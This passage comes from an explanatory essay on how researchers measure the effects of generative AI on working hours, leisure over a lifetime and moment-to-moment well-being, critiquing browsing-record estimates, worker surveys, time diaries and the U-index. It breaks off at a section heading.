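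The lost leisure came mainly from activities without screens, such as relaxing and socialising, while time spent on television, games and recreational computing barely changed. Jiang and colleagues count time spent sleeping, eating and on personal care as leisure once it exceeds seven hours a day. Someone who slept seven and a half hours a night instead of eight would lose three and a half hours of leisure a week under that definition, but none under the one used here.

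### Using old browsing habits to predict adoption

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* uses records of browsing on household computers from 2021 to 2024. Simply comparing adopters with other households would have introduced selection bias. For example, someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites.

They used an instrument instead, which is something that makes adoption more likely but affects the outcome in no other way. Theirs was the share of a household's browsing in 2021 that went to sites whose activities ChatGPT could largely take over, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. Nobody in 2021 was choosing websites with ChatGPT in mind. The estimate is a ratio:

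effect of adopting = effect of the instrument on the outcome ÷ effect of the instrument on adoption

In a sample of 42,886 households, a one-unit increase in the logarithm of exposure raised the chance of having tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024 by 1.9 percentage points and raised leisure browsing between 2022 and 2024 by about 2.9 per cent. Dividing the second effect by the first estimates how much adopting ChatGPT changed the logarithm of leisure browsing. The full calculation gives 1.512, which means that adopters spent about 4.5 times as long on leisure sites as they would have without ChatGPT. Time on productive sites, such as those for shopping, study and job hunting, hardly changed.

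The result applies only to households whose adoption of ChatGPT depended on their earlier browsing. Households that would have adopted it anyway may have responded differently. Interpreting the result this way also requires assuming that a high exposure score never put anyone off adopting.

The hardest assumption to defend is that browsing habits in 2021 affected leisure browsing in 2024 only through ChatGPT. Many of the most exposed sites were for students, including the online school platform Edgenuity and the maths homework site MathXL, and 2021 was a year of remote lessons. A household with a 16-year-old at home in 2021 had a 19-year-old in 2024, who may play more games on the family computer for reasons unrelated to AI. The calculation also divides by 0.019, which magnifies small errors. A 1 per cent increase in exposed households' leisure browsing for some other reason would account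 for about a third of the estimated effect.

To guard against this, the economists compared households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area, and adjusted for the kinds of site each household used in 2021. Trends in exposed and less exposed households did not differ in the year before ChatGPT came out. The gap in leisure browsing opened mostly in 2024, when adoption also picked up. That timing is their best evidence, though a teenager growing up could also produce a gap that widens slowly.

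The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for leisure browsing runs from about 1.1 to 18 times the original amount. For productive browsing, which was reported as "unchanged", the interval runs from a fall of almost two-thirds to nearly a threefold rise, so a large change in either direction is also compatible with the data.

A 4.5-fold increase is hard to reconcile with how little people used ChatGPT. At the end of 2024, 16.3 per cent of households had tried it on their home computer, and it accounted for 0.40 per cent of all browsing time. That works out at about 2.5 per cent of browsing time for households that had tried it, or 15 minutes a week for someone who browses for ten hours.

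### From browsing time to efficiency

The economists concluded that ChatGPT makes productive tasks online faster, which frees time for leisure. As support, they reported that about 80 per cent of browsing in the half hour around each use of ChatGPT was on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than in matched sessions by people who never used it. However, they classed Google as productive, even when someone was looking up a football score, and it accounted for a quarter of all productive browsing in 2021.

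In the estimates, productive browsing stayed about the same while total browsing rose to about 3.5 times its previous level, so the added leisure browsing didn't replace productive browsing. The extra hours must have come from time away from the computer, perhaps from television, sleep or phone use. The records cover only home computers, so watching videos on a laptop instead of a phone looks like an increase in leisure.

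To estimate the gain in efficiency, the economists used the weather to work out how much productive browsing would have grown if ChatGPT had not made it faster. When rain keeps people indoors and total browsing rises by 1 per cent, productive browsing rises by 0.93 per cent and leisure browsing by 1.37 per cent, so productive browsing grows 0.68 times as much as leisure browsing. At that ratio, a rise of 1.512 in leisure browsing should come with a rise of 1.02 in productive browsing. The actual rise was 0.01. In their model, the gap of 1.01 comes from people finishing productive tasks faster, and it converts to an efficiency gain of 176 per cent. If ChatGPT also improves leisure browsing, the estimate falls to as little as 76 per cent in the range they prefer.

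These percentages are smaller than the efficiency gains the model implies. If *δ* is the true gain, the published figure is (1 + *δ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1, where *η* describes how people change the time they give to a task as it gets quicker. At the middle value the economists chose, *η* is about 0.84, so the exponent is only 0.16. Without this scaling, the low figure of 76 per cent implies that productive browsing became about 32 times as efficient, so half an hour of online errands would take less than a minute. ChatGPT may save that much time on a single question about a leaking tap, but it is unlikely to do so on average across all online shopping, study and paperwork. The most likely explanation is that the 4.5-fold estimate is much too high.

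### Asking workers how much time they save

Surveys avoid these statistical difficulties by asking people to estimate what would have happened without AI. The most detailed one so far is *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, for which two Bank of Korea economists surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 51.8 per cent had used generative AI for work, and 37.4 per cent had done so in the previous week.

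The survey asked workers how much weekly time AI had saved or added on each of their main tasks. Workers also rated their output, taking their level before AI as 100. The 3.8 per cent saving mentioned earlier, for people who had used AI in the previous week, comes to 1.4 per cent across all workers. The largest savings were in problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8 per cent, and people with less experience saved more. On average, about 70 per cent of a user's saving came from a single task.

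Time saved had almost no connection with output. The correlation was 0.008, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. The economists concluded that workers mainly took the gains as leisure on the job, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. In a 40-hour week, 1.3 percentage points is about half an hour, while a 3.8 per cent saving is up to an hour and a half, so leisure on the job accounts for well under half of the time saved. The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures are rough guesses, and random errors in people's answers push a correlation towards zero even when the two things are related. 36.1 per cent of users said their output had fallen, which is odd for a tool that saves time. Around 40 per cent of those users blamed not being used to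 AI.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, provides quarterly estimates for the United States from a national online survey. The estimated share of all work hours saved by generative AI rose from 1.4 per cent at the end of 2024 to 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 39.2 per cent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. AI assisted with 6.3 per cent of all work hours, so each hour of work with AI saved about 20 minutes.

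The Census Bureau asked a similar question in March 2026. Besides the workers who saved up to two hours, 15 per cent of recent users said AI had saved them three to four hours and another 15 per cent said more than four. Ten per cent said it had saved no time, and 3 per cent had needed extra time. Across all workers, the average time saved is 1.8 per cent of a 40-hour week if "more than four" means five hours, and 2.5 per cent if it means ten.

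| Survey | Workers who used AI for work in the previous week | Hours saved, all workers |
|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, South Korea, mid-2025 | 37.4% | 1.4% |
| Bick and colleagues, United States, mid-2026 | 39.2% | 2.2% |
| Census Bureau, United States, March 2026 | about 38% | 1.8–2.5% (calculated from the answers) |

The two American surveys agree closely, but that is weak evidence that they are right. Both asked workers how many more hours they would have needed without AI, so they probably have the same errors.

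Some of those errors make the savings look too large. People may remember the email that took two minutes and forget the ten they spent correcting another. AI also leads people to do things they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a manager uses it to summarise a 90-page report that she would never have opened. The summary takes her ten minutes, and she says truthfully that it would have taken three hours without AI. The survey records a large saving, although her day got ten minutes longer. The survey by Bick and colleagues also has no answer option for people whom AI slowed down, because the options run from less than one extra hour to more than four.

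Other errors make estimates of the time saved too low. Some workers hide their use of AI because they think it looks bad, and others may not notice it inside familiar software. Someone who doesn't use AI counts as saving nothing, even if a colleague who uses it now sends them cleaner spreadsheets. Surveys can also miss large savings if their top answer is open-ended. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, and the 9 per cent of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. A survey with a top answer of "more than four hours" would put them in the same group as someone who saved five.

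It's hard to say which errors are larger. But extra work is the most important problem when measuring whether lives are better, because the surveys ask how much longer the same work would have taken and don't record when people went home.

### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Jiang and colleagues measured hours at work, the Korean economists measured the share of the working day that people spend working, and the browsing records cover time at home. All three could change at once. A worker might stay until six instead of half past five, work at a gentler pace, and then watch videos on her laptop instead of visiting a friend.

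An American time diary measures effort poorly. If someone tells the interviewer that she worked from nine to five, her diary will usually show a full day's work, even if she spent part of the afternoon reading the news. Diaries could therefore show the same hours, or even longer ones, while people worked less intensively. Surveys of workers cover the pace of work. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports for the polling company Gallup that frequent users of AI spend less time searching and writing. Most said their mental effort had not changed.

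Another difference is harder to explain. In the browsing records, exposed households changed their behaviour little in 2023 because few had adopted ChatGPT, yet Jiang and colleagues found a gap in working time of almost four hours a week between more and less exposed workers that year. Faster adoption at work than at home could explain this, but surveys from 2023 and 2024 suggest that people took up AI faster at home. Either something else lengthened desk workers' hours in 2023, or Jiang and colleagues' estimate is too large.

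The two studies also seem to disagree about leisure. Jiang and colleagues found that time on screen-based leisure barely changed for people in exposed jobs, while the browsing study found that leisure on home computers multiplied. Both findings could be right if people shifted their leisure from phones and televisions to computers. The results could also differ because the studies covered different people, since someone in an exposed job may live in a household whose browsing was hardly exposed.

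The American diaries for 2024 and 2025 are already public, so researchers could easily extend the comparison of jobs from one year after ChatGPT's release to three, allowing for the data missing because of the government shutdown. They could also replace exposure scores with the adoption rates that Bick and colleagues publish for each occupation. If ChatGPT lengthened the working week, the gap in hours between occupations should have grown as more people used it. If the gap has closed, the 2023 result probably had another cause.

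A trial would give a more convincing answer. An employer that planned to give its staff an AI system could do so in random order. Workers would keep a diary for a full week before and after, covering evenings and weekends, with a column for AI use and another for how hard they were working. The employer would supply a separate measure of output. If weekly working hours vary with a standard deviation of 12 hours, detecting a change of one hour a week would take about 2,300 workers in each group, by the formula used earlier. Measuring each worker twice would reduce that number. Collecting a diary for only one day per worker, as the American survey does, would raise it to about 14,500. Trials in which people stop using AI can answer part of the question sooner, as a later section explains.

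### Who keeps the saved time

Suppose an AI system at the hospital saves Carol an hour a week on letters to patients. What happens to that hour depends largely on her employer.

| What happens to the hour | Who gains directly | What Carol's time diary shows |
|---|---|---|
| She goes home an hour earlier on full pay | Carol | One hour less at work |
| She works at an easier pace | Carol | No change |
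| She handles more appointments | The hospital, or patients who wait less | No change |
| The hospital cuts her shift by an hour | The hospital, which saves $20 | One hour less at work |

If Carol goes home an hour early, her time diary looks the same whether she is on full pay or loses an hour's wages, so researchers need to know her pay as well as her hours. They also need a measure of effort, because pay and hours don't show whether she is working at an easier pace.

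The Korean results best fit the explanation that workers used at least part of the time they saved to work at an easier pace. Those who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even when their output had not changed. The effect was small, and someone who saved the average 3.8 per cent would report a rise of about 0.15 on a scale from −5 to +5.

Workers can choose how to use the time AI saves them only while nobody raises their targets. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* describes an October 2026 poll of 1,068 full-time workers in computer-based jobs. Forty-six per cent of those who used AI said their employer expected them to handle more after they started using it, and 26 per cent put saved time into extra tasks. The poll's sponsor, Hubstaff, sells software for tracking workers' time, so it has a commercial interest in the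 subject. Seniority may matter as well, since managers generally have more freedom to leave when the work is done. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers disagree with those bosses.

Jiang and colleagues used a standard model of employment to explain why better tools might lengthen the working day. In the model, a worker's pay is

pay = *α* + *βX*

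where *X* is output, *α* is a fixed amount and *β* is the worker's share of what she produces. This *β* has nothing to do with the one in their hours estimate. If AI makes each hour more productive, an extra hour brings in more money, so the worker has a reason to stay longer. AI can also help the employer see how hard someone is working, which makes it safer to tie pay to output and so to raise *β*. Workers who can bargain for a good share of the gain become better off, and people who are better off usually want more free time. Workers who can't bargain have less reason to cut their hours.

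Their data partly support this account. In jobs where AI mainly helps workers rather than replacing them, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 2.8 more hours of work a week. Where employers were competing hard for skilled workers, the increase was 3.3 hours smaller, enough to cancel the average effect. In occupations suited to remote work, workers more exposed to AI monitoring also worked longer after 2020, while the self-employed, who have no boss to monitor them, did not. But the pandemic changed much else about remote work in 2020, and the self-employed are only about a tenth of the people in the diary data.

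Firms seem to have kept some of the gain. Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose staff were more exposed to AI earned higher returns on their assets. Wages were higher in jobs that AI complements, so workers gained money too. But on the recruitment site Glassdoor, workers in more exposed jobs gave their employers very slightly lower ratings, including for work-life balance, and complained more often about surveillance. People who review their employers online are not a random sample of workers. Still, workers in more exposed jobs may have been paid for longer hours they would rather not have worked.

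Customers can also end up with the saved time. When many firms sell similar products, competition may force them to pass on their savings as lower prices or faster service, which leaves less to share with staff. Jiang and colleagues found that hours rose less where firms had more power over their prices, although the difference was statistically significant on only one of their two measures. If Carol's hour goes into answering the phone faster, patients spend less time on hold. The few minutes saved on each call would appear in the patients' diaries but not in a survey of hospital staff.

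## Adding up leisure over a whole life

Suppose AI makes Carol's hospital efficient enough to improve her pension, and she retires at 64 instead of 65. Surveys of her working week would not record the gain, because her hours would stay the same until she left. But one year without paid work frees more time than ten years of half hours saved on paperwork. To count gains like this, researchers have to add up free time over a whole life.

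### How free time moved between ages

In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2009) used employment records, censuses, school statistics and time diaries to estimate how Americans had spent their time since 1900. The average worker's week fell from 53 hours in 1900 to less than 38 in 2005. Paid work per person aged 14 and over fell by only 4.7 hours a week, because many more women took paid jobs. Extra schooling took up about two of those hours, household production fell by only about half an hour, and leisure rose by 3.7 hours a week.

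| Age | Weekly leisure, 1900 (hours) | Weekly leisure, 2005 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| 18–24 | 37.6 | 42.6 |
| 25–54 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 55–64 | 37.4 | 41.5 |
| 65 and over | 47.9 | 61.7 |
| Everyone 14 and over | 36.9 | 40.6 |

People over 65 gained almost 14 hours of leisure a week, while people in the middle of life gained none. Teenagers replaced about 18 hours of paid work with about as much school. An average for all ages doesn't show these differences, and it also rises as the population gets older, even if people of each age spend their time as before. Ramey and Francis attribute between 0.4 and 1.1 hours of the gain in the average to the ageing of the population.

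In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that productivity would grow four- to eightfold within a century and that people would struggle to fill their spare time. By the time Ramey and Francis were writing, American productivity had grown 5.6-fold, but leisure had grown by only 3 per cent. That is a good reason to doubt that efficiency gains from AI will turn into free time on their own.

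### The formula, and whose life it describes

Lifetime leisure adds up the free hours at each age, counting each year only to the extent that a person can expect to live through it:

lifetime leisure = Σ *S*(*a*) × [8,760 − *W*(*a*) − *H*(*a*) − *E*(*a*) − *P*(*a*)]

*S*(*a*) is the chance of being alive at age *a*, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The other letters stand for the yearly hours that people of that age spend on paid work, household production, schooling and personal care.

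Ramey and Francis calculated weekly leisure by subtracting other uses of time from the week's 168 hours. They allowed 77 hours for personal care, mostly sleep, at every age, and added 10 per cent to work and school hours for commuting. In 2005 people aged 25 to 54 averaged 31.3 hours of paid work, 3.1 of commuting and 24.3 of household production, which left about 32 hours of leisure.

Researchers also have to choose between a period account and a cohort account. A period account combines this year's death rates with this year's leisure hours at each age to describe the life of an imaginary person. Statisticians can calculate it as soon as the year's data come out, but today's 20-year-olds may never retire under the pension rules that today's 70-year-olds did, and in a recession the account treats one bad year for jobs as if it were permanent. A cohort account follows people born in the same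 year through their actual lives, but researchers can't complete it until all of them have died.

Ramey and Francis estimated lifetime leisure by birth cohort, counting from age 14. An American born in 1890 who reached that age could expect 95,984 hours of leisure, and one born in 2000 could expect 142,678, or 49 per cent more. They attributed virtually all of the increase to longer life. Their figures suggest that longer life accounts for about three-quarters of it, since life expectancy at 14 rose from 47.0 to 63.6 years while average weekly leisure also rose, from 39.3 to 43.1 hours. The weekly average rose so little partly because more people lived through middle age, when leisure is scarcest.

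The later figures are projections, because Ramey and Francis assumed that hours at each age would stay at their 2005 level. Someone born in 2000 turned 14 in 2014, so all the hours in that person's account come from the 2005 pattern, which makes it effectively a period account.

In *Working Less and Living Longer*, Ausubel and Grübler (1995) made openly period-based estimates of lifetime hours of paid work in Britain, multiplying average career length by weeks worked a year and hours worked a week. The total fell from 124,000 hours in 1856 to 69,000 in 1981. For men, the shorter working week accounted for about 80 per cent of the fall. Women's lifetime hours hardly changed after 1931, because longer careers cancelled out shorter weeks. These figures leave out schooling and housework, so they can't show how much of the reduction in paid work became leisure.

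Longer lives don't seem to have brought more work. Hazan (2009), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Supply*, found that expected lifetime working hours did not rise with life expectancy among American men born between 1840 and 1970. The model in *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply* (2013) shows how better survival could make more schooling worthwhile yet lower lifetime working hours. If AI lengthened lives, most of the extra time would probably go to leisure, judging by this history, though governments could change that by raising pension ages.

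### What counts as leisure

The influential paper *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) compared American time diaries from five surveys between 1965 and 2003 and found that men had gained roughly 6 to 9 hours of leisure a week and women 4 to 8. The gains are ranges because the paper used four definitions of leisure, from the narrowest, which counts only entertainment, socialising and recreation, to the broadest, which counts everything except paid and household work.

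Ramey (2007), in *How Much Has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, reworked the same data and found that some of the gain came from changes in coding. In the surveys up to 1985, Aguiar and Hurst had counted lunch and coffee breaks at work as work. The 2003 survey recorded most of these breaks with other meals, so measured work fell by more than two hours a week because of the coding change alone. The 2003 survey also merged yard work with gardening, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as leisure. Ramey corrected both problems, took gardening and pets out of leisure, and moved basic childcare and care for other adults into household production.

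| Definition of leisure | Weekly gain 1965–2003, Aguiar and Hurst's version (hours) | After Ramey's changes (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, socialising, recreation, gardening and pets | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| The above plus sleep, meals and personal care | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| The above plus childcare | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Everything except paid and household work | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The estimates run from 2.1 to 8.3 hours, a gap about twelve times Carol's half hour. Ramey's case is strongest on meals and yard work, where the definition changed between surveys. How to classify childcare is a matter of judgement. Aguiar and Hurst argue that nobody can buy the bond between a parent and child, while Ramey points out that parents can hire childminders.

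The result also depends on who is counted. Aguiar and Hurst left out retired people and noted that lifetime leisure must therefore have risen much more than their figures show. A 2006 draft by Ramey and Francis averaged over the whole population, including children, and found leisure per person about the same as in 1900. The published version covered only people aged 14 and over and found the gain of 3.7 hours.

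For measuring AI's effect, keeping the definition of leisure fixed matters more than getting it right. Reclassifying ten minutes a day of chatbot use from household management to leisure would raise recorded leisure by 70 minutes a week, more than twice Carol's half hour.

### Half an hour a week from 20 to 80

Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* extends Ramey and Francis's figures for paid and household work to 2023, but only for ages 25 to 54, which leaves out retirement. Nobody appears to have published a lifetime account of AI's effects, though the arithmetic is easy to sketch.

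If Carol's son turns 20 this year, lives to exactly 80 and has the average leisure that Ramey and Francis found at each age in 2005, he will have about 131,000 hours of leisure over those 60 years. The fifteen years after he turns 65 are a quarter of that period but contain 37 per cent of the leisure.

| Change in his life | Calculation | Leisure gained (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant saves him half an hour every week | 0.5 × 52 × 60 | 1,560 |
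| He retires a year earlier | 40 hours × 45 weeks | 1,800 |
| He lives one more year in retirement | 61.7 hours × 52 weeks | about 3,200 |

The half hour adds 1.2 per cent to his leisure only if he uses an assistant all his life and never fills the saved time with more chores. Retiring a year early would also save him about 180 hours of commuting, but older men do more housework, which would use up most of that time. All three figures assume that he is certain to be alive at the time. If he had an 85 per cent chance of reaching retirement, the expected gain from retiring a year early would fall to 1,530 hours.

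Illness would take up part of the extra year of life. Ramey and Francis roughly estimate that people over 65 had 28 days of disabling sickness a year in the mid-1990s. At 13 waking hours a day, that removes about 360 of the 3,200 hours.

The formula also misses gains inside the working day, because it subtracts every paid hour. If the 1.3-point rise in on-the-job leisure among Korean AI users lasted for a 45-year career of 1,800 hours a year, it would add about 1,050 hours of leisure, but the formula would count none of them.

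### When free time is unwelcome

Suppose Carol's son loses his job to an AI system at 45 and spends a year looking for another. The formula adds about 1,800 hours to his lifetime leisure, the same as if he had retired a year early.

Diaries suggest that the true figure would be lower, but still large. *The Increase in Leisure Inequality* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2008) compares working-age American men by job status between 2003 and 2005. Among those with no education beyond high school, employed men had 104 hours of leisure a week, counting sleep and meals, and unemployed men had 128. The difference comes to about 1,250 hours a year. Roughly half of the time freed by unemployment went to leisure, and much of the rest went to housework, childcare and other duties. Men who were too disabled to work had 144 hours, so counting leisure alone would rank them as the best off.

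One repair is to separate the free time that people choose from the free time forced on them. Aguiar and Hurst split the change in a group's average leisure into two parts:

change in leisure = change in share out of work × extra leisure of people out of work + changes among people whose job status is the same

Between 1985 and 2003–05, employment among these less educated men fell from 89 to 83 per cent. Men without jobs had about 33 more hours of leisure a week than men with jobs, so the 6-point fall in employment added about 2 hours to the group's average. That average rose by 2.5 hours, so about four-fifths of the apparent gain came from more men being out of work. If AI raises leisure by putting people out of work, the same calculation would show it.

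A lifetime total of leisure can't show whether a person wanted to stop working. A 60-year-old whose employer replaces her with software may tell an interviewer that she has retired, and Aguiar and Hurst's sample excludes retired people. A receptionist whose shift is cut by an hour against her wishes still counts as employed. Interviewers could ask people whether they would take a job, or more hours, at their old rate of pay, but people who have given up hope of finding work may say no.

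*The Human Utility Factor* (2026) tries to build this distinction into a weekly budget for a world with AI. After 13 hours a day for sleep, travel and personal care, a full-time worker has 55 hours left from Monday to Friday, with 40 going to work, 7 to family and 8 to rest. If automation removes *h* hours of work, family time becomes 7 + *αh* and rest becomes 8 + *βh*. For someone whom automation leaves in insecure work, *α* and *β* are both zero. This reflects the idea that free hours can be worthless, but if the worker lost four hours of work, the budget would account for only 51 of the 55 hours. The worker still spends those four hours somehow, perhaps applying for jobs, so it would be better to count them and record them as unwanted.

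Another fix is to weight each hour by how much people enjoy it. In a 1985 survey that Ramey and Francis used to decide which activities counted as leisure, Americans rated their enjoyment of different activities from 0 to 10. Paying bills scored 5.2, paid work 7, gardening 7.1, television 7.8 and sleep 8.5. With these weights, each hour of paperwork AI saves adds 1.9 points if Carol's son gardens instead and 2.6 if he watches television. But the weights also make unemployment look better, since an unemployed man swaps work at 7 for television at 7.8 and sleep at 8.5. The scores are averages, so they miss that he may enjoy television less after eight months of looking for a job.

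Even a perfectly accurate measure of how much people enjoy their leisure would miss changes in the quality of their work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* suggests that AI could make workers better off by replacing drudgery with more fulfilling tasks, even if their hours stayed the same.

Men who had not finished high school gained 8.7 hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003–05, counting sleep and meals as leisure, while male college graduates lost 2.2. The gap was about the same size after Ramey corrected the earlier figures. Job losses explain only about a quarter of the growth since 1985 in the leisure gap between men with and without education beyond high school. Even among employed men, those with less education had 4 more hours of leisure a week, and television accounted for all of the difference.

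Comparisons between education groups over time are limited because the make-up of the groups changes. In 1965, 73 per cent of the people in Aguiar and Hurst's sample had no education beyond high school, but by 2003 only 42 per cent did. Less educated Americans also die younger, so a lifetime account needs separate survival rates for each group. Otherwise it would include years of retirement that many of them never reach.

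The split by sex matters because men and women do different amounts of household and paid work, and AI may save time on either. Between 1900 and 2005, American women aged 25 to 54 cut their household production from 50 to 31 hours a week, while men raised theirs from under 4 to 17. An assistant that handles school forms and shopping lists would still save women more time, on average, while one that shortens the paid working day would save men more.

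### Effects that would take decades to appear

Despite these flaws, lifetime leisure can reflect changes in retirement and length of life that barely affect weekly measures. Six more months of retired life would give Carol's son as much leisure as a lifetime of saved half hours. A full extra year would raise his average weekly leisure only from 42.0 to 42.3 hours. If AI helped doctors prevent deaths in middle age, the weekly average could fall, because more people would live through the busiest part of life.

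AI could lead people to retire earlier or later. Higher pay or investment returns might let people leave work sooner, and layoffs might force them to. Tools that make a job less tiring might persuade others to stay on, which would reduce their lifetime leisure even though they preferred to keep working. Better health could also have either effect, since a healthier 66-year-old can enjoy retirement more and can also keep working.

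Someone who is 20 in 2026 will turn 65 in 2071 and 80 in 2086, so a completed cohort account of people who had AI assistants throughout adult life is about sixty years away. A period account would show changes in death rates and retirement within a year or two. But a treatment that prevents cancer in people in their forties adds most of the extra years of retirement decades later, and by then new drugs, pension reforms and changes in diet will have affected the same figures. Researchers would also have no similar group without AI to compare with the people who had it.

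Until then, employment among people aged 55 to 64 is probably the most useful early sign. If 5 per cent of them stopped full-time work because of AI, and that share held for a generation, average lifetime leisure would rise by 900 hours (5 per cent of 1,800 hours a year, over ten years). That is more than half of what the assistant's half hour adds over sixty years. Whether it is a gain depends on how many of them wanted to stop.

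## Asking people how they feel during the day

A year of forced unemployment and a year of early retirement can add the same number of hours to someone's lifetime leisure, although they feel very different. To tell them apart, researchers ask people how they feel as the hours go by. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who defined happiness over a period as the sum of a person's pleasure and pain at every moment in it. In practice researchers split the day into episodes and take an average:

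experienced well-being = Σ *hⱼuⱼ* / Σ *hⱼ*

Here *hⱼ* is the length of episode *j* in hours and *uⱼ* is how the person felt during it. A time diary supplies the hours, but feelings are harder to measure because people remember them badly. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) describes a 1993 experiment in which people held a hand in water at 14°C and rated their pain from 0 to 14. The average rating rose from 4.0 after ten seconds to 8.4 after a minute, then fell to about 6.5 over the next half minute as the water warmed by one degree. When people looked back on such episodes, they ignored how long the pain had lasted and gave most weight to the worst moment and the end. Similarly, someone who spends three irritable hours with a chatbot before it solves her problem may remember the evening as a good one.

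### Prompts at random moments

Experience sampling avoids this by asking people on the spot. A researcher might split the waking day of Carol, the hospital receptionist, into six blocks and have an app buzz her phone at a random moment in each. She records what she was doing just before the buzz, where she was, who was with her, and how happy, tired, angry or impatient she felt. After two weeks the researcher has up to 84 reports from her.

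When prompts arrive at random times, the share that catch people doing an activity is a fair estimate of the share of their time it takes. If Carol uses AI for 15 minutes of a 16-hour day, about 1.6 per cent of prompts will catch her using it, or one or two in a fortnight. Prompts at fixed times are easier to answer and to compare from day to day, but people can plan around them, and a prompt at 8 p.m. misses the morning. Asking for a rating before and after each use works better for something as brief as a question to a chatbot.

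Even before-and-after ratings need a comparison to show how much a chatbot helped. *Generative Confidants* (2026) is a diary study of people who turn to AI for emotional support. Most participants (22) described difficult feelings that gave way to better ones during or after a chat. But people tend to look for support when they feel at their worst, and many bad moods lift without help, so some of the relief might have come without the chatbot.

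Repeated answers from the same person solve a different problem, which is that some people are gloomier than others. Suppose Carol rates her mood 6 when she is using an assistant and 7 the rest of the time, while a colleague who never uses one always answers 4. If each supplies the same number of prompts without AI, those prompts average 5.5, so AI appears to raise mood by half a point. For Carol, the only person who uses it, mood is a point lower. Researchers therefore estimate

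mood of person *i* at prompt *t* = *αᵢ* + *β* × (1 if using AI, 0 if not) + error

where *αᵢ* is that person's usual mood, so that *β* compares each person only with herself. This still isn't the effect of AI. Carol uses her assistant for paperwork, which she dislikes, so the researcher should compare paperwork with AI to paperwork without it. Even then, she may save the assistant for the worst forms.

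### Reconstructing yesterday

Prompting large samples several times a day is difficult, so Kahneman, Krueger and three colleagues developed a cheaper alternative, the day reconstruction method. People divide the previous day into episodes and note when each began and ended, what they were doing, where and with whom. They then rate the strength of nine feelings, such as happiness, worry or anger, from 0 ("Not at all") to 6 ("Very Much"). Going through the day in order helps them recall the feelings. Researchers used an early version with 909 working women in Texas.

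The American Time Use Survey included a shorter version throughout 2010, 2012 and 2013 and from March to December 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Well‐Being Module Microdata Files*. After the diary, interviewers asked how people had felt during three activities picked at random. The Pew Research Center's *How Does the American Time Use Survey Measure People’s Feelings?* explains that sleep and grooming did not count and that an activity had to last at least five minutes, so a two-minute question to a chatbot would not have qualified.

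The module's last round ended eleven months before ChatGPT came out, so its data cover only how activities felt before generative AI. In older rounds, a programming error made interviewers less likely to ask about certain activities until 25 March 2013, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Variables collected in the ATUS Well-being Module* (2014). If the bureau revived the module for 2027 and 2028, when it plans to ask about AI, researchers could at least see whether people who use AI feel better or worse than others while doing the same chores.

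### Turning a day into a score

An average of ratings assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6, and that one person's 4 matches another's. Kahneman and Krueger proposed the U-index, the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state, to avoid those assumptions. An episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest feeling in it is a negative one:

U-index = hours in episodes whose strongest feeling is negative ÷ total hours

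Take a Sunday on which Carol does her paperwork without an assistant, with three feelings instead of nine.

| Episode | Hours | Happy | Stressed | Worried | Counts as unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast and chores | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Paperwork | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Lunch with her son | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Garden with a friend | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Cooking and dinner | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |
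| Television | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Getting ready for Monday | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

Four of her 16 waking hours are unpleasant, so her U-index is 25 per cent. If an assistant moves half an hour from paperwork to the garden, it falls to about 22 per cent. Suppose the assistant also makes the remaining paperwork calmer, so that her stress drops from 4 to 2. The U-index does not change, because her stress is still higher than her happiness, which is 1. If her happiness during paperwork then rises to 3, all 90 minutes count as pleasant and the index drops to 12.5 per cent. The index changes so abruptly because it ignores how strong feelings are. In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) conceded to critics that they had not tried to capture every aspect of well-being.

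Over a whole week, Carol's half hour lowers her U-index by less than half a percentage point. Spending that time in the garden instead raises her average mood by about 0.013 points on the 0-to-10 scale used earlier. Assuming that average mood varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a trial would need about 196,000 people in each group to detect that change, according to the formula used for time diaries. Measuring everyone before and after would reduce the number, but the trial would still be too large for a research budget. Mood surveys are better suited to changes that affect many hours of the day, such as loneliness, poor sleep or losing a job.

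### What distorts the answers

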